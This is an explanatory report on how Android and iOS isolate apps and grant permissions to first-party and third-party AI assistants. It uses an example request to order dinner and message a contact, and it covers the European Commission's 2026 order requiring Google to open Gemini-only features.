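# How Phone Operating Systems Grant Access to AI Assistants: First-Party and Third-Party Permissions, and Who Controls Them

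## How phone operating systems isolate apps and grant permissions

An AI assistant on a phone is software that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them. Google makes Gemini for Android, the operating system it develops and that Samsung and many other manufacturers put on their phones. Apple makes Siri for iOS, which runs only on iPhones. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude come from companies without a phone operating system, and users install them from an app store like any other app.

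An AI assistant can answer a question with little more than an internet connection, but to run an errand it has to work through other apps, such as a food-delivery app to order a meal or a messaging app to send a message. Android and iOS both restrict apps' access to one another. The company that makes the operating system can grant exceptions to the apps it chooses, and Google has granted many to Gemini. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), which explains an order the Commission gave Google in July 2026, many of the Android features that matter most to an assistant are "almost exclusively available to Gemini".

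### How Android keeps apps apart

Android confines each app to its own files, memory and process, an arrangement called a sandbox. It does this with user accounts, which shared computers use to stop one person from opening another's private files. Android assigns the accounts to apps instead of people. According to *Application Sandbox*, part of Google's documentation for the Android Open Source Project, every app receives its own user ID and runs in its own process. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, enforces the separation. A food-delivery app's order history belongs to that app's ID, so the kernel blocks an assistant running under a different ID from opening the file. The assistant's programming language makes no difference, because the check happens beneath all app code. On a properly configured phone, an attacker generally has to compromise the Linux kernel to escape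 the sandbox.

User IDs do not stop an app from exposing its own files, though. Developers used to make files readable by every app on the phone, sometimes carelessly, and private data leaked. Android addresses this with SELinux, which enforces rules that app developers cannot loosen. According to the Android Open Source Project, SELinux works by default denial, blocking whatever the rules do not explicitly allow, even for processes that run with the highest privileges. Android 5.0 enforced the rules everywhere but gave all third-party apps the same label, so SELinux separated them from the system while only user IDs separated them from each other. Since Android 9, each ordinary app written for that version or later has its own SELinux sandbox, and its developer can no longer make its files readable by every app. To share data, the developer has to build a component that provides specific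 items when other apps request them.

Apps still need things outside their sandboxes. A photo app, for example, reaches the camera through Binder, Android's channel for calls between processes. The Android Open Source Project's *Binder overview* describes the app sending a request to a camera server, a separate process that operates the hardware on the app's behalf. According to aospbooks' *Binder IPC*, a chapter of an online book about Android's source code, the kernel writes the caller's user ID into the call, so an app cannot pretend to be another app. The receiving process reads the ID, checks whether that app holds the right permission, and complies or refuses. An assistant that needs the microphone or the contacts list makes the same kind of call, so its access depends on which permission the receiving process requires and who can hold it.

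Android also restricts an app's ability to press buttons in other apps. A tap reaches an app as an "input event", a message giving the touch's position and timing, which software can also generate. The Android Open Source Project's master list of permissions includes INJECT_EVENTS, which lets its holder send keystrokes and touches to "ANY window". Without it, an app can send them only to its own windows. Android once let every app call the injection function, then checked whether the target window belonged to the caller. The Android Open Source Project's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission* now requires the caller to hold the permission. Android gives it to the system and to the shell, the command line that developers use for testing. Users can't grant it through a dialog. The main way around this restriction is the accessibility service, a type of app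 made for disabled users, which can read the screen and press buttons in other apps once the user has switched it on.

### How iOS does it

Apple isolates apps differently, with much the same result. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that each app gets a home directory, called its container, in a randomly assigned place when the user installs the app. The app can reach anything outside its container only through services that iOS explicitly provides. All third-party apps on an iPhone run under the same user, named "mobile", so user IDs cannot be what keeps them apart. IAIK's *iOS Application Security* (2024), a set of lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, explains that Apple has placed checkpoints throughout the kernel's functions, and each one checks a policy before allowing an operation.

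The policy depends partly on entitlements, which are labels inside an app that name things the app may do, such as use iCloud. According to a developer guide on Mintlify, the developer turns on a capability in Apple's programming tool, and Apple generates a profile that contains the matching entitlements. The tool then digitally signs them into the app, and iOS verifies them when the app starts. Editing an entitlement after signing would break the signature. For some personal data, iOS also asks the user for permission, much as Android does.

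Apple reserves certain entitlements for its own software. Normally an iPhone app cannot write new program code into memory and then run it, which blocks a class of attacks. Safari, Apple's browser, needs to do this to run the JavaScript on web pages quickly, so Apple gives it what it calls the "Apple-only dynamic code-signing entitlement". This exemption predates today's assistants and is unrelated to them, but they depend on similar ones, in which the platform maker bans something for a good security reason and exempts its own product.

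Apple and the European Commission disagree about whether that arrangement is a problem. Objecting to a draft of the Commission's order to Google, Apple (2026) describes arbitrating access to sensitive data as the primary duty of a modern operating system, and argues that outside developers lack the system maker's incentive to look after users. Apple has a stake here, since it says openly that it does not want the same measures on the iPhone. Part of its argument still holds, because sandboxing does not distinguish a helpful assistant from spyware when both request permission to read other apps and press their buttons. Someone has to decide which apps to trust, and on Android, who decides depends on the permission.

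### Who grants each kind of permission

Android grants some permissions automatically when the user installs an app, because Google considers them to pose very little risk. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, Google's guide for app developers, calls these normal permissions. Internet access is one of them, and it matters more for assistants than the label suggests, because it lets any installed assistant send what the user types to a language model on its maker's servers without a permission prompt.

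Android controls microphone access more strictly. The user grants or denies it in a dialog that appears while the app is running, and Google calls this a runtime permission. Android 6 introduced this system. Before that, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*, users accepted all of an app's permissions when they installed it, and manufacturers and mobile carriers could preinstall apps with permissions already granted, without notifying anyone. Android can still grant runtime permissions in advance to apps that the phone needs for basic functions, and it can fix some of those grants so that users can see them in settings but not withdraw them. The details of these advance grants come from AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of Android's internal guide (AICP is a community-built version of Android).

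Permission to draw over other apps, which would let a malicious app cover a real login form with a fake one, takes more effort to grant. The user has to open the "Special app access" page in the phone's settings and flip a switch for that app. According to AICP's guide, Android deliberately makes these grants "very heavy weight" so that the user really understands what they are for.

Android grants other permissions in bundles through roles, which Android 10 introduced. An app that takes on a role, such as the phone's browser or text-messaging app, receives the permissions that role requires. According to Android Developers, the app must first qualify by containing certain components, then the user must agree, and Android withdraws the privileges if the app later loses the role. An app that becomes the default for text messages gains access to the phone, contacts, messages, storage, microphone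 and camera at once. Android also has a role for the phone's assistant. User consent is not always involved, since Android Developers also lists a photo gallery role that only an app shipped with the device can have.

Users cannot grant the remaining permissions, which come in two forms. A signature permission, such as INJECT_EVENTS, goes only to apps that carry the same digital certificate as the operating system or the app that defined the permission. Each phone maker signs its own build of Android, so the manufacturer's own apps can qualify. A privileged permission goes to apps that the manufacturer installs in a special system folder before sale. Clearing every app's temporary files requires a privileged permission, though an app with the system's certificate can also hold it.

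The manufacturer must also list each privileged app, and the privileged permissions it may or may not have, in a configuration file described in the Android Open Source Project's *Privileged permission allowlist*. If a privileged app requests a privileged permission that the file does not mention, a phone with Android 9 or later will not start. An app cannot gain privileged permissions through an update, because Android considers only those that the preinstalled version requested. An assistant from the app store was never in the special folder for privileged apps, so its user cannot grant it a privileged permission.

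Google's newest tools for assistants have their own access controls. AppFunctions lets apps declare actions that an assistant may call. To call them, the assistant needs both a permission and a place on a list of approved callers, according to aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*. Computer Control, which lets an assistant operate other apps on a hidden virtual screen, has a separate permission.

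### First-party, third-party and preloaded assistants

These rules determine what an assistant can access. A first-party assistant is made by the company that controls the operating system, such as Gemini on Android or Siri on iOS. Any other assistant is third-party. The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android* (2026) describes the difference before the Commission's order. Someone who downloads ChatGPT or Claude gets an app, whereas a "user who uses Gemini gets an operating system feature."

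That contrast leaves out the phone maker, which can install an assistant before the phone is sold. This preloaded assistant may well come from an outside company. According to AICP's guide, Android places no restriction on which apps a manufacturer puts in the privileged folder, so it can be "really any app including 3rd party apps". The guide describes preinstalling outside companies' apps this way as common practice, though it advises against it. A manufacturer that strikes a deal with an AI company can therefore put that company's assistant in the folder, list the permissions it should have, and sell phones on which the assistant has powers that the same program could never get if downloaded to a different brand of phone.

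Preloading therefore gives an app an intermediate level of access. A privileged app still lacks signature-only permissions such as INJECT_EVENTS unless the manufacturer also signs it with the system certificate, which is unlikely for an outside company's app, according to the guide. Google can limit the manufacturer's choice further, because new versions of the system software must pass compliance tests before they ship, and a test can list the only apps allowed to hold a given permission.

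The middle status does not exist on the iPhone. Apple licenses iOS to no other manufacturer, so only Apple could preload an outside company's assistant. On Android, the middle status explains why the Commission specifies "user-installed" assistants when it complains that Google shuts them out. A preloaded assistant may already have some of the access that user-installed ones lack.

### Four stages of an assistant's work

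The Commission sorts the eleven features in its order into four groups, which can also describe any assistant on any phone. Invocation is how the user starts the assistant, by a button, a gesture or a spoken phrase. Context is the information the assistant can get about the user's situation from the screen, other apps' data, or sensors such as the microphone and location receiver. Action is what it can do in other apps and in the phone's settings. Computing resources are what it uses to run, including language models stored on the phone and permission to keep working while the user does something else. Invocation has two of the eleven features, and the other groups have three each.

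The stages depend on each other. An assistant needs access to past orders to know which dish to choose. If it can't press buttons, it can only give advice, even if it can see everything.

One example can illustrate all four stages. An Android user says, "Order my usual dinner and tell Anna I'll be late," once to Gemini and once to another company's assistant, installed from the app store. The Commission explains its order with nearly the same example, in which an assistant opens a food-delivery app, picks the dish from a prompt such as "as usual", and fills in the delivery details.

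A person can do this errand in a minute or two, but both halves of the request are difficult for software. The phone's screen may be off, so something has to be listening for the user's voice. To know what "usual" means, the assistant needs the user's earlier orders, which the food-delivery app keeps in its own sandbox or on its maker's servers. "Anna" is an entry in the contacts list, and perhaps also a conversation in one of several messaging apps. To place the order, which costs real money, the assistant must either use an ordering function that the food-delivery app offers to other software or work through the app's menus and buttons as a person would. It then has to send the message through a different app. A language model has to interpret the request, on the phone or on a distant server, and the assistant has to stay running until the job is done, even if the user has put the phone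 in a pocket.

Both attempts involve the same phone, apps and user. Neither assistant's maker owns the food-delivery app or the messaging app, and the user is willing to grant every permission the phone offers.

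## How an app becomes the phone's assistant and how users summon it

The user has to summon either assistant before it can order dinner, and the phone's screen may be off at the time. Gemini starts when the user says "Hey Google". The assistant from the app store is at first just an icon that the user has to find and tap. Android lets the user make it the default assistant by giving it the assistant role, which brings it closer to Gemini without making the two equal.

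### What an app must declare

The assistant role, unlike the photo gallery role, is open to apps from the store if they contain the required components. The developer lists these in the app's manifest, a file that Android reads when the user installs the app.

An Android app needs only one of two components to qualify as the phone's assistant, according to the Android Open Source Project's list of roles. The first is an activity, Android's name for a single screen of an app, which opens when the user asks for help and receives some information about what the user was doing, such as which app was in front. The second is a voice interaction service, a background component that is always on, recognizes speech and holds conversations with the user. The developer must also declare that the service can handle these requests for help. The activity is less work to build, but Android doesn't keep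 a process running for it.

A service that runs constantly and can use the microphone would be an attractive target for hijacking. The developer therefore has to protect it with a permission called BIND_VOICE_INTERACTION, which prevents other apps from abusing the service, according to Google's developer reference page *VoiceInteractionService*. The assistant holds the microphone permission itself, but any program that tries to connect to the service must hold BIND_VOICE_INTERACTION, and only Android itself can.

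The sample manifest in the Android Open Source Project's *App development*, a guide to building assistants for cars, shows the remaining entries. It declares that the service supports requests for help and can start from the lock screen. It also declares a speech-recognition service, which Android expects of every voice assistant, and requests the microphone permission. An independent developer can write all of this without a special signature from Google or a deal with a phone maker.

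The user then selects the app as the default assistant in the phone's settings. Only one app can hold the role at a time, so the new app replaces Gemini. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, treats this limit as Google's design choice. The limit makes sense for a button, which has to open something in particular. It is harder to justify for spoken phrases, since a phone could listen for several names and start whichever assistant the user called.

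### What the role gives

Once the user has chosen an assistant with a voice interaction service, Android starts that service and keeps it running so that it can, for example, listen for a wake word in the background. Because the service is always running, Google tells developers to keep it small and to put heavier work, including displaying the interface, in a second service that runs in its own process during a conversation.

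On phones that use the power button this way, holding it down also starts the app that has the assistant role. Android can play a visual effect as the assistant starts, but only if the assistant has turned the effect on. Users can also start the assistant from the lock screen if its developer has declared support for this, in which case the assistant has to open a screen that Android can show on top of the lock screen.

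When a conversation opens, the assistant gets its own window and can request a screenshot and a description of what the app in front is displaying. Suppose the user is looking at last week's receipt in a food-delivery app, holds the power button and says "the same again". An assistant with the role can work out what "the same" refers to without access to the app's files. Users can turn this off in the system settings, and according to Google's reference for these sessions, the assistant then never receives the data.

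### The long press that stays with Google

An Android screen has either a home button or a thin bar called the navigation handle at the bottom, depending on the user's navigation setting. Long-pressing either one opens one of Google's own tools, usually Circle to Search, which lets the user search Google for something on the screen by drawing around it. Scott Morton describes the gesture as the most prominent way to call up help with what is on the screen, and says that it leads only to Circle to Search and Gemini.

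The power button opens whichever assistant the user chooses, and a rival opened this way can still appear in a window and receive the screen's contents. The long press does not follow that choice, so a user who replaces Gemini still gets Google from a long press in every app. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the Commission's order, argues that a rival can be invisible to users most of the time if Gemini is easier to reach. How strongly this applies to the long press depends on how often people use each gesture. The argument is stronger for wake words, because a third-party assistant has no easy substitute for them.

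### How a wake word works

Google's wake phrases on phones are "Hey Google" and "OK Google". "Hey Gemini" first appeared in November 2026, on smart glasses that run a version of Android, according to Bhatia's *"Hey Google" has had a good run* (2026). To detect any wake phrase, part of the device has to listen all day on battery power.

*A big win for Android interoperability* (Nibeaudeau, 2026) describes how Android detects a wake word in two stages. Timothy Nibeaudeau was shut out of this system as a developer of the Android app for Home Assistant, free software that controls lights, heating and other household devices and has its own voice assistant. In the first stage, a small model listens on a digital signal processor (DSP), a separate chip that handles audio with a fraction of the power the main processor would need. This model runs in an isolated process that has no network access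 and cannot pass on any audio until it hears a possible match. A stronger model on the main processor then checks the match, and the assistant opens only if the second model confirms it. Some false alarms from the small model are acceptable because each one uses the main processor only briefly.

Most current phones have such a chip. According to Nibeaudeau, Android blocks access to it for everyone except Google and the phone's manufacturer. For example, to install the Android Open Source Project's own sample assistant with wake-word detection, a developer has to take full control of the phone's system files, copy in a permissions file and create a folder for the app among the privileged apps. Phones sold in shops don't allow the first step. The sample also has to use a phrase that the phone's existing assistant already supports. Access to the chip is therefore a privileged permission, which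 a preloaded assistant can have if the manufacturer agrees.

Home Assistant's community tried for three years to offer a wake word anyway. Early versions stopped hearing the phrase every time the phone restarted. The developers settled on running a small detection model inside the app, on the main processor, and the feature reached users in 2026 with a choice of "Okay Nabu", "Hey Jarvis" and "Hey Mycroft". The app has to keep the microphone open and the processor working constantly. Nibeaudeau reports that battery use rose from roughly 1% to 15% with detection switched on. Nibeaudeau was also lobbying the Commission to open the chip, so the figure calls for some caution. But Home Assistant's *2026.3* (2026), the release notes for the feature, also warned users of a "noticeable impact on battery life" and suggested ways to switch detection on and off automatically, and a developer has little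 reason to invent a defect in its own new product.

The workaround has two other drawbacks. Android shows a green dot whenever an app is using the microphone, so the dot stays on as long as Home Assistant is listening. The user also has to make Home Assistant the default assistant, because Android will not otherwise keep its service running after a restart. Someone who wants to control the lights with "Okay Nabu" therefore can't keep Gemini as the default.

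Nibeaudeau argues that Google's restriction makes it easier for an app that listens all day to eavesdrop, although preventing eavesdropping is the obvious argument for the restriction. Gemini's detection runs in an isolated process that cannot send audio anywhere. An app that is denied this process needs full access to the microphone, so its users have to trust its maker. Nibeaudeau's argument seems right for the listening stage, since Android already has the isolated process and could run other companies' models in it. It doesn't address what an assistant's maker does with the audio after a match, but that question applies to Gemini too.

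The European Commission has ordered Google to open the long press and wake-word detection to other assistants by 1 August 2027 and, within another year, to let several wake words run at the same time, but Google has appealed (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

### Summoning an assistant on the iPhone

iOS has nothing like Android's assistant role. Siri is the system's assistant, and a user who prefers another one cannot put it in Siri's place. Apple (2026), announcing a rebuilt version called Siri AI, listed the ways to start it: saying "Hey Siri", pressing the side button, or swiping down from the Dynamic Island, the black area around the front camera.

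Other assistants can use only the features that iOS offers to any app. A developer can use App Intents, Apple's framework for declaring what an app can do, to provide a ready-made action such as "start a voice conversation". The user can find the action in Spotlight, the iPhone's search screen, or assign it to the Action button, a programmable button on newer models. An app can also offer a widget, a small panel on the home screen or lock screen that opens it with a tap. To open one of these assistants by voice alone, the user has to ask Siri, so Siri receives the request first.

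The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reported in June 2026 that Apple had built a system called Extensions, which would let users send particular tasks to a chatbot such as Claude without leaving Siri, but had then left it out of its annual developer conference. Under that design, users would still summon Siri.

Japan is the exception, because since iOS 26.2, released in December 2025, iPhone users there have been able to make the side button launch a voice assistant other than Siri. In November 2025, a long press on the button still opened Siri and users could not change that, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 Lets iPhone Users in Japan Replace Siri With Third-Party Assistants* (2025). Apple's *Changes to iOS in Japan* presents the new option as one of several steps to comply with a Japanese competition law. heise online's *Apple's Siri can be replaced* described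 Japan as the first region where Apple allowed such a direct alternative to Siri.

Users can launch a voice-based conversational app from the iPhone's side button only if their Apple Account is set to Japan and they are physically in the country, according to Apple's *Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone*. To opt in, the developer must add an entitlement to the app and declare an "activate" action that opens the voice screen and starts recording immediately. 9to5Mac reported that Apple also added requirements for these apps to its developer license agreement.

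Even then, the button does less for an outside app than for Siri. In *iOS 26.2*, a blog post written before the release, Tsai (2025) suspected that recording would begin only after the app had opened, so users could not start talking as soon as they pressed the button, and that they would end up in the assistant's app instead of back where they were. Apple's sample code is consistent with this, since it runs the action in the foreground and only then starts the audio. The button opens an app but does not provide the always-running service that Android's assistant role includes, and "Hey Siri" still works only for Siri.

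### Summoning each assistant to order dinner

On Android, Gemini needs one step from the user to take the dinner order if "Hey Google" is on. The number of steps for the other assistant depends on how much the user sets up beforehand.

| How the user starts it | Done once | Done every time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, by wake word | Turn on "Hey Google" | Speak |
| Other assistant, as an ordinary app | Install it, allow the microphone | Unlock the phone, open the app, tap its microphone button, speak |
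| Other assistant, with the assistant role | The same, then make it the default in settings | Hold the power button, speak |
| Other assistant, with its own wake word | The same, then turn on detection and choose a phrase | Speak |

The last row applies only if the assistant's maker has built a wake word, as Home Assistant has. Home Assistant's *Assist on Android* lists five steps for turning it on: opening the app, going to its settings, finding the assistant page, enabling detection and selecting a phrase. The wake word then works with the phone locked, although the user has to wait for a prompt before giving the command.

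The gap between the built-in assistant and its rivals is small when the user is holding the phone, because holding a button for a second is easy and the default has to be changed only once. The gap is wider when the user is cooking, one of the Commission's examples of when people need a wake word. If the user's hands are wet, Gemini can listen for its wake word using almost no battery, while a rival can listen only by draining it. On an iPhone, users can summon Siri by name, but not another company's assistant.

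If the other assistant starts, by any route, it has the sentence about dinner and Anna. If it holds the assistant role, it can also request whatever was on the screen, which is probably just the lock screen if the phone has been lying on the counter.

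## How assistants read the screen, app data and sensors

The dinner request doesn't specify which dish is the usual one or which Anna to write to. The assistant may find these facts on the current screen or in data that apps have stored on the phone. Other clues come from the microphone, camera and location receiver, which can run all day. Android lets any default assistant read the screen briefly, but reserves most of the longer-lasting access for software that Google or the phone maker installs.

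### The current screen

When the user summons the default assistant, whoever makes it, the assistant receives the text on the screen and a screenshot. Android Developers explains that the app on screen can add details. A music app can name the album on display, and a food-delivery app could name the restaurant and dish on a receipt so the assistant would not have to guess from the layout. Users can turn off access to the text and the screenshot separately.

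The snapshot covers only the moment of the request, so the assistant can't see an address the user read in a chat ten minutes earlier. Android has another system for this, called Content Capture, which Google's *ContentCaptureManager* describes as "real-time, continuous capture of application activity, display and events". In Google's example, someone receives a restaurant's address in a chat, and the phone offers to fill it in when they open a map app. Android does this by reporting text to a background service as it appears, changes or disappears, in batches so that the phone doesn't slow down.

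The phone maker supplies the Content Capture service. Users can turn Content Capture off but cannot replace the service. The service has its own list of apps it may monitor, so it does not necessarily capture everything. An assistant from the app store cannot take the service's place, even if it holds the assistant role.

### Data that apps have stored

AppSearch is a search engine inside the phone. Apps give it structured items, such as an email with a subject line or an order with a restaurant and a dish, and it can answer text searches of them without an internet connection. According to Google's *AppSearch*, an app can keep its index private or contribute to a central one that covers the whole phone. The central index is more useful to an assistant because a single search could find a flight in the email app and a meeting in the calendar.

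Most apps can search the central index only for their own items and any that another app has explicitly shared with them. Android checks the receiving app's certificate before giving it access to shared items. One component, which Google's reference page calls the "System-designated global querier", can search much more widely and displays items from many apps on the system's own screens. Google includes apps' items on those screens by default, but developers can opt out.

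The assistant role also gives some access to the index. Android's source code, in the e Foundation's published copy for its own version of Android, contains a permission to search the data that apps have made visible to the assistant role. Android Developers lists this permission among the visibility settings developers can choose. Google's Ting (2022), in *Permission to access shortcuts in AppSearch to Launcher and Assistant*, used the same method to show app shortcuts (links to particular parts of an app) to the default assistant.

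A rival that becomes the default should therefore be able to read some of the index, but it would lose that access if the user switched back to Gemini. The European Commission has ordered Google to give outside assistants the same central access as its own services, whether or not they are the default. Assistants will still find only what apps have contributed. If the food-delivery app keeps past orders on its company's servers and never adds them to AppSearch, even Gemini can't find them there.

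### Microphone, camera and location

Any assistant can ask the user for access to the microphone, camera and location, but all-day access is harder to get. Android cuts off an ordinary app's microphone and camera after the user leaves the app, unless it keeps a service running with a visible notification. If an app uses location in the background, Android has to remind the user afterwards.

Preinstalled software can get access to some data more easily than other apps can. Android Open Source Project's *Android roles* lists several roles that only preinstalled services can hold. One gives access to sound around the phone, for example to recognize a song playing in the room. Another gives access to audio from videos and calls, which the phone can caption. A third gives access to camera data, which the phone can use to keep the display lit while the user is looking at it.

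Android 17's compatibility rules, which the Android Open Source Project publishes for phone makers, generally require a visible indicator while software uses the microphone or camera continuously. The rules exempt services that hold one of these roles and run in a protected environment, so a phone can recognize songs all day without showing the green dot that Home Assistant's wake word detection keeps on the screen. The Commission's order also covers this continuous stream and requires Google to offer it to others under the same user consent conditions that apply to Google.

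### The protected environment

Google calls its protected environment Private Compute Core. According to Android Authority, it contains Android System Intelligence, the system app behind features such as live captions. The Android 17 rules require such an environment whenever a phone captures sensitive screen, app or sensor data without a clear user request or a visible indicator.

Software in the environment runs separately from other system components and has no direct internet access. It must encrypt the data it stores. Data can leave the environment if the user starts that particular transfer, or if a technique such as combining results from many phones keeps individuals from being identified. Any network traffic goes through a separate gateway app, whose source code must be public. Users must be able to erase what the environment has collected.

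These rules protect users from Google as well as from intruders. The services in the environment receive the continuous capture, but the Gemini chatbot that the user talks to does not. The services can share the capture with other apps only if the user takes a direct action, such as pressing a button, each time.

As with wake words, this kind of isolation could also restrict another company's software. But large language models usually run on their makers' servers, so screen data would have to leave the phone to reach them. Google built Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, to address this problem. 9to5Google's *Google makes Pixel 10 Magic Cue 'more timely'* (2025) describes it as a sealed cloud environment that Google cannot look into. The phone encrypts the connection and uses remote attestation to check that the server is running the expected software. A rival would have to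 build something similar, use a smaller model on the phone, or ask users to trust it with their data. Opening this part of Android is therefore harder than opening wake-word detection, where the software only has to recognize a phrase.

Google has also tried sharing predictions instead of data. Contextual suggestions, a feature 9to5Google found on Pixel 10 phones running Android 16, lets apps use the phone's predictions to time their own suggestions without seeing the underlying data. This is safer, but an assistant that receives only Google's predictions can't draw its own conclusions from the data.

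### Magic Cue

Magic Cue is Google's main product for suggestions based on context. It runs on Google's Pixel phones and offers information or actions without being asked. In Google's example, a user calls an airline to rebook a delayed flight, and Magic Cue finds the flight number in a confirmation email in Gmail and shows it during the call.

The suggestion appears quickly because Magic Cue does much of the processing in advance. According to Google's *Get personal suggestions on your Pixel with Magic Cue*, it processes new data while the phone charges and needs 24 hours after setup before it can suggest anything. Users choose which apps it draws on, with a separate switch for recent screen activity. In spring 2026 it was available only on four Pixel 10 models in nine countries, and Ireland was the only EU country among them. Most Android users therefore have Gemini but not Magic Cue.

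Google also warns users to check suggestions before acting on them, especially changes to contact details, invoices or appointments. An obvious reason is that anyone can email a false phone number or a fake invoice to a Gmail user.

After a month with the phone, a reviewer for Android Authority had seen Magic Cue respond during only one call, when it showed a flight the reviewer had already taken instead of the upcoming one. It showed nothing during calls to a ticket seller and a venue, although the tickets were in Gmail. This is one person's experience from before Google added Private AI Compute to improve Magic Cue. Still, it suggests that Google's access has not yet given the company much of a lead in this product.

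### What an assistant from the app store can use instead

Screen sharing lets any app see the screen for longer than the snapshot does. Android must warn the user and ask for consent at the start of every session, then show a notification until the session ends. The assistant can watch as the user moves between apps, which helps it answer questions like "which of these settings is wrong?" The Android 17 rules require phones to leave out windows with one-time passwords and other sensitive content, such as login details and card numbers. Because the user has to start each session, screen sharing can't supply background knowledge as Content Capture does.

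Notification access lasts longer. The user turns it on once in the phone's settings, after a warning that the app will be able to read personal information such as contact names and the text of messages. The assistant can then read other apps' notifications as they arrive, such as a text message or a food delivery update. It can read only what apps put in their notifications, and nothing from before the user turned on access. Android now hides one-time codes from most apps with this access.

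Connected accounts avoid the phone's restrictions. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, let users sign in to Gmail or Google Calendar and allow the assistant to read them online. The assistant's servers get the data directly from Google's servers, so the connection works equally well on an iPhone. This may be the best substitute for finding the flight number, because the confirmation email is in Gmail. But the user has to ask for it, since the assistant doesn't detect the call to the airline. The user's mail also passes through the assistant maker's servers, and the permission lasts until someone withdraws it. Connected accounts don't give access to chat apps that store messages only on the phone.

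Contacts and the calendar on the phone are simpler, because a runtime permission covers each. An accessibility service can read far more than any of these.

### Siri AI on the iPhone

Apple describes two kinds of context for Siri AI. On-screen awareness lets the user refer to what is on the screen, as in "send this to Anna". Personal context lets Siri use information from the user's messages, email, calendar and other apps. When Apple first demonstrated personal context in 2024, a presenter asked when their mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email.

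Apple can read its own apps' data, but other developers have to supply theirs through App Intents, the same framework that lets them declare actions. A developer describes the kinds of item in the app, such as an order or a reservation, and can add these items to the iPhone's own search index. The developer can also have the app report which item is on the screen, so that Siri can interpret "this" in a request. As with AppSearch, the app's developer decides what to contribute.

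In the summer of 2026, third-party apps still gave Siri little data. In *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, Lovejoy (2026) reported that a test version of iOS 27 let Siri read from other companies' apps, but the only examples so far were electric-car apps that gave the remaining battery charge. A colleague of Lovejoy's tried it with a different car and got no reading.

Outside assistants do not have equivalent access on the iPhone. They can ask permission to use contacts, calendar, photos, the microphone and location, and users can share a screenshot with them or start a screen broadcast. They cannot search what other apps have supplied to Siri, and in Japan, assigning the side button to an outside assistant does not give it a snapshot of the screen.

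### How an app can keep its content private

An Android developer can mark a window as secure with a setting called FLAG_SECURE, which keeps the window's contents out of the snapshot and stops Content Capture. Android applies the setting before any assistant receives the data, so it covers both first-party and third-party assistants. However, the developer has to mark every window separately, including pop-up dialogs, and an app can still choose to pass information to the assistant from a secure window. Restricting accessibility services requires a different flag, which heise online's *Android 17* describes as an optional protection for developers.

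FLAG_SECURE also blocks the user's own screenshots. Developers used to have a narrower way to refuse Content Capture, but Google has deprecated it for apps written for Android 17 and now directs them to FLAG_SECURE. A food-delivery company that wants to keep its receipts out of the phone maker's capture would therefore have to stop customers from taking a screenshot of a receipt to split the bill.

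Developers can opt out of having the data they store in AppSearch appear on the system's screens, or they can contribute no data at all. The same is true of Siri's index on the iPhone, although iOS gives developers no general way to stop users from taking a screenshot and asking an assistant about it.

None of these settings protect copies of the data held elsewhere. Even if an airline marks every window in its app as secure, Magic Cue can still find the flight number in the confirmation email, because that email is in the user's Gmail account.

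### Finding the usual dinner and the right Anna

The lock screen doesn't show what the user's "usual" order is, so Gemini's best source is the food-delivery app's data in AppSearch, if the app has contributed its orders. Otherwise, Gemini can look for receipts in Gmail, if the user has let it read their mail. Several receipts for the same dish from the same restaurant would be enough to identify the order.

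The other assistant can do nearly as well if the user has connected Gmail to it. As the default assistant, it may also be able to search whatever the delivery app has made visible to the assistant role. Without either source, it has to ask the user, but only once if it remembers earlier conversations.

Identifying Anna is easier, because both assistants can read the contacts list with the user's permission. If the list contains two Annas, the assistant needs a clue to which one the user means, such as whom the user writes to most or expects for dinner. Notification access would help the outside assistant if Anna had sent a message since the user granted that access, and a calendar entry for tonight's dinner would help either assistant. Without such a clue, either assistant should ask which Anna the user means before it sends anything.

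## How assistants call functions that apps declare

Once an assistant knows which Anna the user means, it has to send the message through an app that another company made. Android's official way to do this is AppFunctions, which lets the app declare an action such as sending a message. The assistant supplies the details, and the app carries out the action without anyone opening it or tapping its buttons. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* compares this to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. An MCP tool usually runs on a company's server, while an app function runs inside the app on the phone and uses the data the app already has there.

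### One call from start to finish

The developer of a note-taking app, for example, writes a function called createNote, lists its parameters (a title and the text of the note) and describes each one in plain language. An assistant's language model uses these descriptions to judge whether the function fits a request, so a vague description can leave the function unused. Google's programming library puts the declarations into a file, and Android adds the functions to the AppSearch index.

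An assistant finds createNote by searching that index. Android shows the entries only to assistants it has approved, a condition Liao (2025) added to the code in *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*. If the user says "make a note that the boiler is leaking", an approved assistant picks createNote, fills in the title and text, and sends the request to Android. It can't send the request straight to the note-taking app, because the app accepts function calls only from the operating system.

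A developer who writes as utzcoz traced the next steps in a March 2026 reading of Android's source code. Android first checks that the caller's user ID matches the app it claims to be. It then checks whether an employer that manages the phone has switched AppFunctions off. Next, it checks that the assistant has the necessary permission and has access to this particular app. According to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise*, assistants also get no data through this system from the work profile, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps.

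The last check is whether the function is turned on. An app can turn its functions on and off, so a food-delivery app could disable its ordering function while the user is signed out. If any check fails, the assistant gets an error and the app never receives the request.

If every check succeeds, Android starts the app if necessary, runs the function and returns the result. The result can include access to particular files. In Google's first public example, the owner of a Samsung Galaxy S26 asks Gemini for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery, and the photos appear in Gemini. Gemini receives only what the function returns, without gaining access to the gallery app's sandbox.

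Android then logs which assistant called which app, when, for how long, and whether the call came from a user's request or a schedule. It deletes entries after seven days. utzcoz describes no step where the user confirms an individual call, so it is up to the assistant or the app to check with the user before spending their money.

Android 17 added functions that exist only while a particular screen is open. Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* gives the example of a function that returns the contents of the note the user is looking at. When the user opens an approved assistant over that screen, the assistant can look up the screen's functions. It can then handle a request like "add milk to this" without guessing from a screenshot what "this" is.

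### Who may call another app's functions

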